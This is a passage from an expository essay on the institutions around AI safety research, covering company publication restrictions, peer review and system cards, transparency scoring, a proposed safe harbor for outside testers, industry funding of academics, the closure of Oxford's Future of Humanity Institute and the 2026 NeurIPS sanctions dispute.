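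Industry's role appears to shrink in Stanford HAI's lists of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, but these counts exclude joint papers with universities. Google alone had seven papers on the 2024 list, so at least one of them must have been a collaboration.

Universities and old industrial firms rank higher when AI safety is defined broadly. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, eight of the ten most prolific organisations are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles. The ten leading companies include Robert Bosch, best known for car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

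Conferences therefore handle most safety papers but relatively few from the companies whose models cause the most concern. In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 conference papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth came from people outside the established safety organisations and their funders. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had a traceable connection to those organisations or funders. The newcomers probably depend more on conferences for recognition than well-known companies do, so conference rules may influence them more.

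Neither sector studies deployed systems much. Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to access, since companies hold the records of how people use their systems and where those systems fail. They add that academic partnerships often come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. This requirement lets a company block publication, which most ethics boards and conferences cannot do.

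Staff counts are even rougher. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This estimate gives a sense of scale but is too imprecise to compare companies with universities, partly because an engineer who builds a misuse filter may or may not count as safety staff.

### Safety research without peer review

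Stanford HAI counted about 62,500 AI publications from 2024 in preprint repositories, roughly a quarter of that year's total. Some will have appeared in journals or at conferences since. The share outside peer review is probably higher for safety research, but there is no complete count. The LessWrong post excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which by its own account make up a large part of the field. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the index they used, and had to collect them from the company's website. They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. These are some of the most consequential safety publications, because companies use them to explain why they think a model is fit for release.

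Skipping peer review has advantages. Reviewing for NeurIPS takes months, and a test of a new model is most useful on the day people start using it. A company can also publish a long list of failures that a conference might reject for lacking a new method. Reviewers could not have checked much of this work, since they do not rerun experiments and usually have no access to unreleased models. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

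When a company publishes a system card without peer review, the main loss is that no outsider has permission to object before publication. The company chooses the tests, the threshold for concern and which results to include. Nobody sends the document to an ethics reviewer, and no editor can ask for a missing comparison. Peer review would not supply independent replication, which Navaie found in none of ten alignment papers, but it would at least produce written questions that the company had to answer.

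Academics have built a partial substitute by reviewing the field as a whole. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and its drafts went to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. They could weigh published claims against one another but could not make a company release data. The report makes no policy recommendations.

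### How companies decide what to publish

A company can restrict its researchers more tightly than any conference can, because it employs them. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Gebru says Google fired her over the dispute, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper passed peer review, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, published it in 2021.

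Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its vetting of research papers in 2025 to protect its lead. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes this to a Financial Times report that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

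Publishing only favourable comparisons is the most worrying of these for safety, because outsiders who read a company's papers will then overestimate its models, even if every paper is accurate.

In October 2025, Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reported that FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, had to put its work through additional review before publication. It cited two people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* mentions six, and says that LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, had considered stepping down in September, partly over a colleague's appointment. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, because extra review can delay or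 discourage a paper without forbidding it.

That December, Wired reported a similar complaint about OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter said the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

These reports rely mostly on anonymous employees, and none of the companies has published its full rules. Still, several people at different companies described the same direction of change, and commercial pressure is a plausible reason for it. Internal review could also do some good by stopping papers that would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a paper for safety, for profit or because it was weak. A public log of withheld work, like the one Navaie proposes, would help outsiders distinguish these cases.

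Strict publication rules may lead some researchers to leave a company. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, on people who left DeepMind over the previous year. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. But Meta has reportedly made its review stricter too, so pay, projects and other considerations must also have mattered.

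### Influence without authority

Academics can influence companies even though they can't give them orders. Luccioni and colleagues partly credited NeurIPS for reviews at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford. They described these reviews as systems for approving projects, so a conference practice may have spread to a stage where it could stop research. But the NeurIPS chairs quote no document from Microsoft or DeepMind and do not describe what either company did before. Their claim that the two companies changed their practice is an assertion, and they have good reason to believe in the NeurIPS process. Stanford's review is well documented, but it started in 2020, the same year as the NeurIPS requirement, so the conference can have been only one of several influences.

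There is better evidence that public scoring changes company practice. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and policies. The ten companies in the first edition averaged 37 points. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the average for 14 companies was 58. The request prompted developers to disclose information they had not made public before, on an average of about 16 questions each.

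The average transparency score later fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the AI Index. Part of the fall may come from changes to the transparency index, since its third edition added harder questions and new companies. But Stanford HAI's separate data on model releases also show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or training data size for several of their largest models. Companies seem to have answered the researchers' questions when it suited them and stopped when secrecy became more valuable.

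Other academics want legal protection for people who test AI systems from outside. A researcher who probes a commercial model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers acting in good faith, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. One objection is that malicious users would also claim to be doing research, so someone would have to decide who qualifies. Strauss and colleagues think companies may need legal protection too, because records of how their systems behave in use could expose them to lawsuits. The letter shows strong support among researchers, but it doesn't show that any company changed its terms.

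Companies sometimes ask academics to examine results from models that nobody else can use. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Researchers had long assumed that no method could do this in substantially fewer than n² steps, but the paper gives one that takes about n^1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

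Outside scrutiny worked well here because any competent reader can check a proof without access to the model. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers that November could also do their work without it. But to check a claim that an unreleased model will not deceive its users, a reader would need the model, the test records and permission to run new tests. These two cases are also not evidence that company practice has changed, because Anthropic chose the experts and the timing and could choose differently next time.

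### Who pays for academic research

Academics are useful as outside critics only if their funding leaves them free to criticize. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this with the tobacco industry's support for research on smoking, and argued that money can influence which questions researchers ask even if funders give no instructions. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, found that ties to large technology companies became much more common among highly cited papers at NeurIPS and ICML between 2008–09 and 2018–19.

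Neither study shows that funding changed anyone's results. The best evidence that it can comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined many studies of drug and device research and found that company-sponsored work was 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The effect in AI could be much smaller, because a drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product, while a technology company may give a professor an unrestricted grant to study almost anything.

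Defenders of industry funding add that many university groups could not otherwise afford the computing power to study large models. A professor who refuses the money may be more independent but learn less about these models. Some readers also find the tobacco comparison too strong, because cigarette makers were hiding a harm they knew about. But industry funding may still influence which questions researchers ask. Researchers could test this by comparing what professors published before and after receiving a grant, with unsuccessful applicants as a control group.

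Replacing company money with philanthropy would also concentrate funding. In the LessWrong count, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, while ten credited the next philanthropic funder. A field that depends on one foundation may neglect topics that foundation considers unimportant, a concern close to Silva's complaint about race.

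### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A university can end a line of research through ordinary administration, without any committee judging it unethical. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large risks to humanity, and wrote *Information Hazards* there. Shevlane and Dafoe worked at the institute's centre for AI governance when they analysed the offense-defense balance of research.

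The institute said it faced growing "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university said it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. It recognised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue such work.

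Oxford has given no detailed public explanation, so most of the available account comes from the institute's side. Some people connected the closure with a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The email may have made the institute harder to defend, but the hiring freeze began more than two years before the apology. A university has legitimate reasons to control a unit that uses its name, including fair hiring and proper accounts, and the institute's staff acknowledged that their way of working fitted poorly with the faculty's.

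The research largely continued outside the university. The governance centre had become an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe and Shevlane, who had helped work out when publication is dangerous, both went to DeepMind, which later restricted its own publications. A faculty can freeze hiring without explaining what research this prevents, whereas an ethics board that refuses a project must give reasons, which the researchers can answer.

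### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Conferences depend on people who are free to go elsewhere, as NeurIPS discovered in March 2026. NeurIPS had stated in its new handbook that it could not accept papers from anyone on a US sanctions list, or from anyone it reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with a listed party. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the list included 873 Chinese entities.

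On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and stop reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which would make a NeurIPS paper worth less to a Chinese academic's career. Two more scientific societies protested the next day, and one, the Chinese Association of Automation, also called for a boycott. On 27 March NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and rewrote the policy. The China Association for Science and Technology still announced it would stop funding travel to the 2026 conference and not count papers accepted there in its evaluations.

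NeurIPS backed down within two days of the first call for a boycott. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, but it also fits the organisers' explanation that the text went further than they had intended. NeurIPS had a lot to lose from a boycott. Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, eight of the ten academic institutions with the most papers are Chinese. The conference also needs Chinese reviewers to get through its submissions.

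NeurIPS was still subject to US law after the apology. It said it welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals", which leaves room to exclude some. The conference had tried to go further than its participants would accept, and they had a credible alternative.

Even if all the large conferences adopted an unpopular safety rule together, a country's scientific societies could still respond as China's did and send their members to conferences at home.
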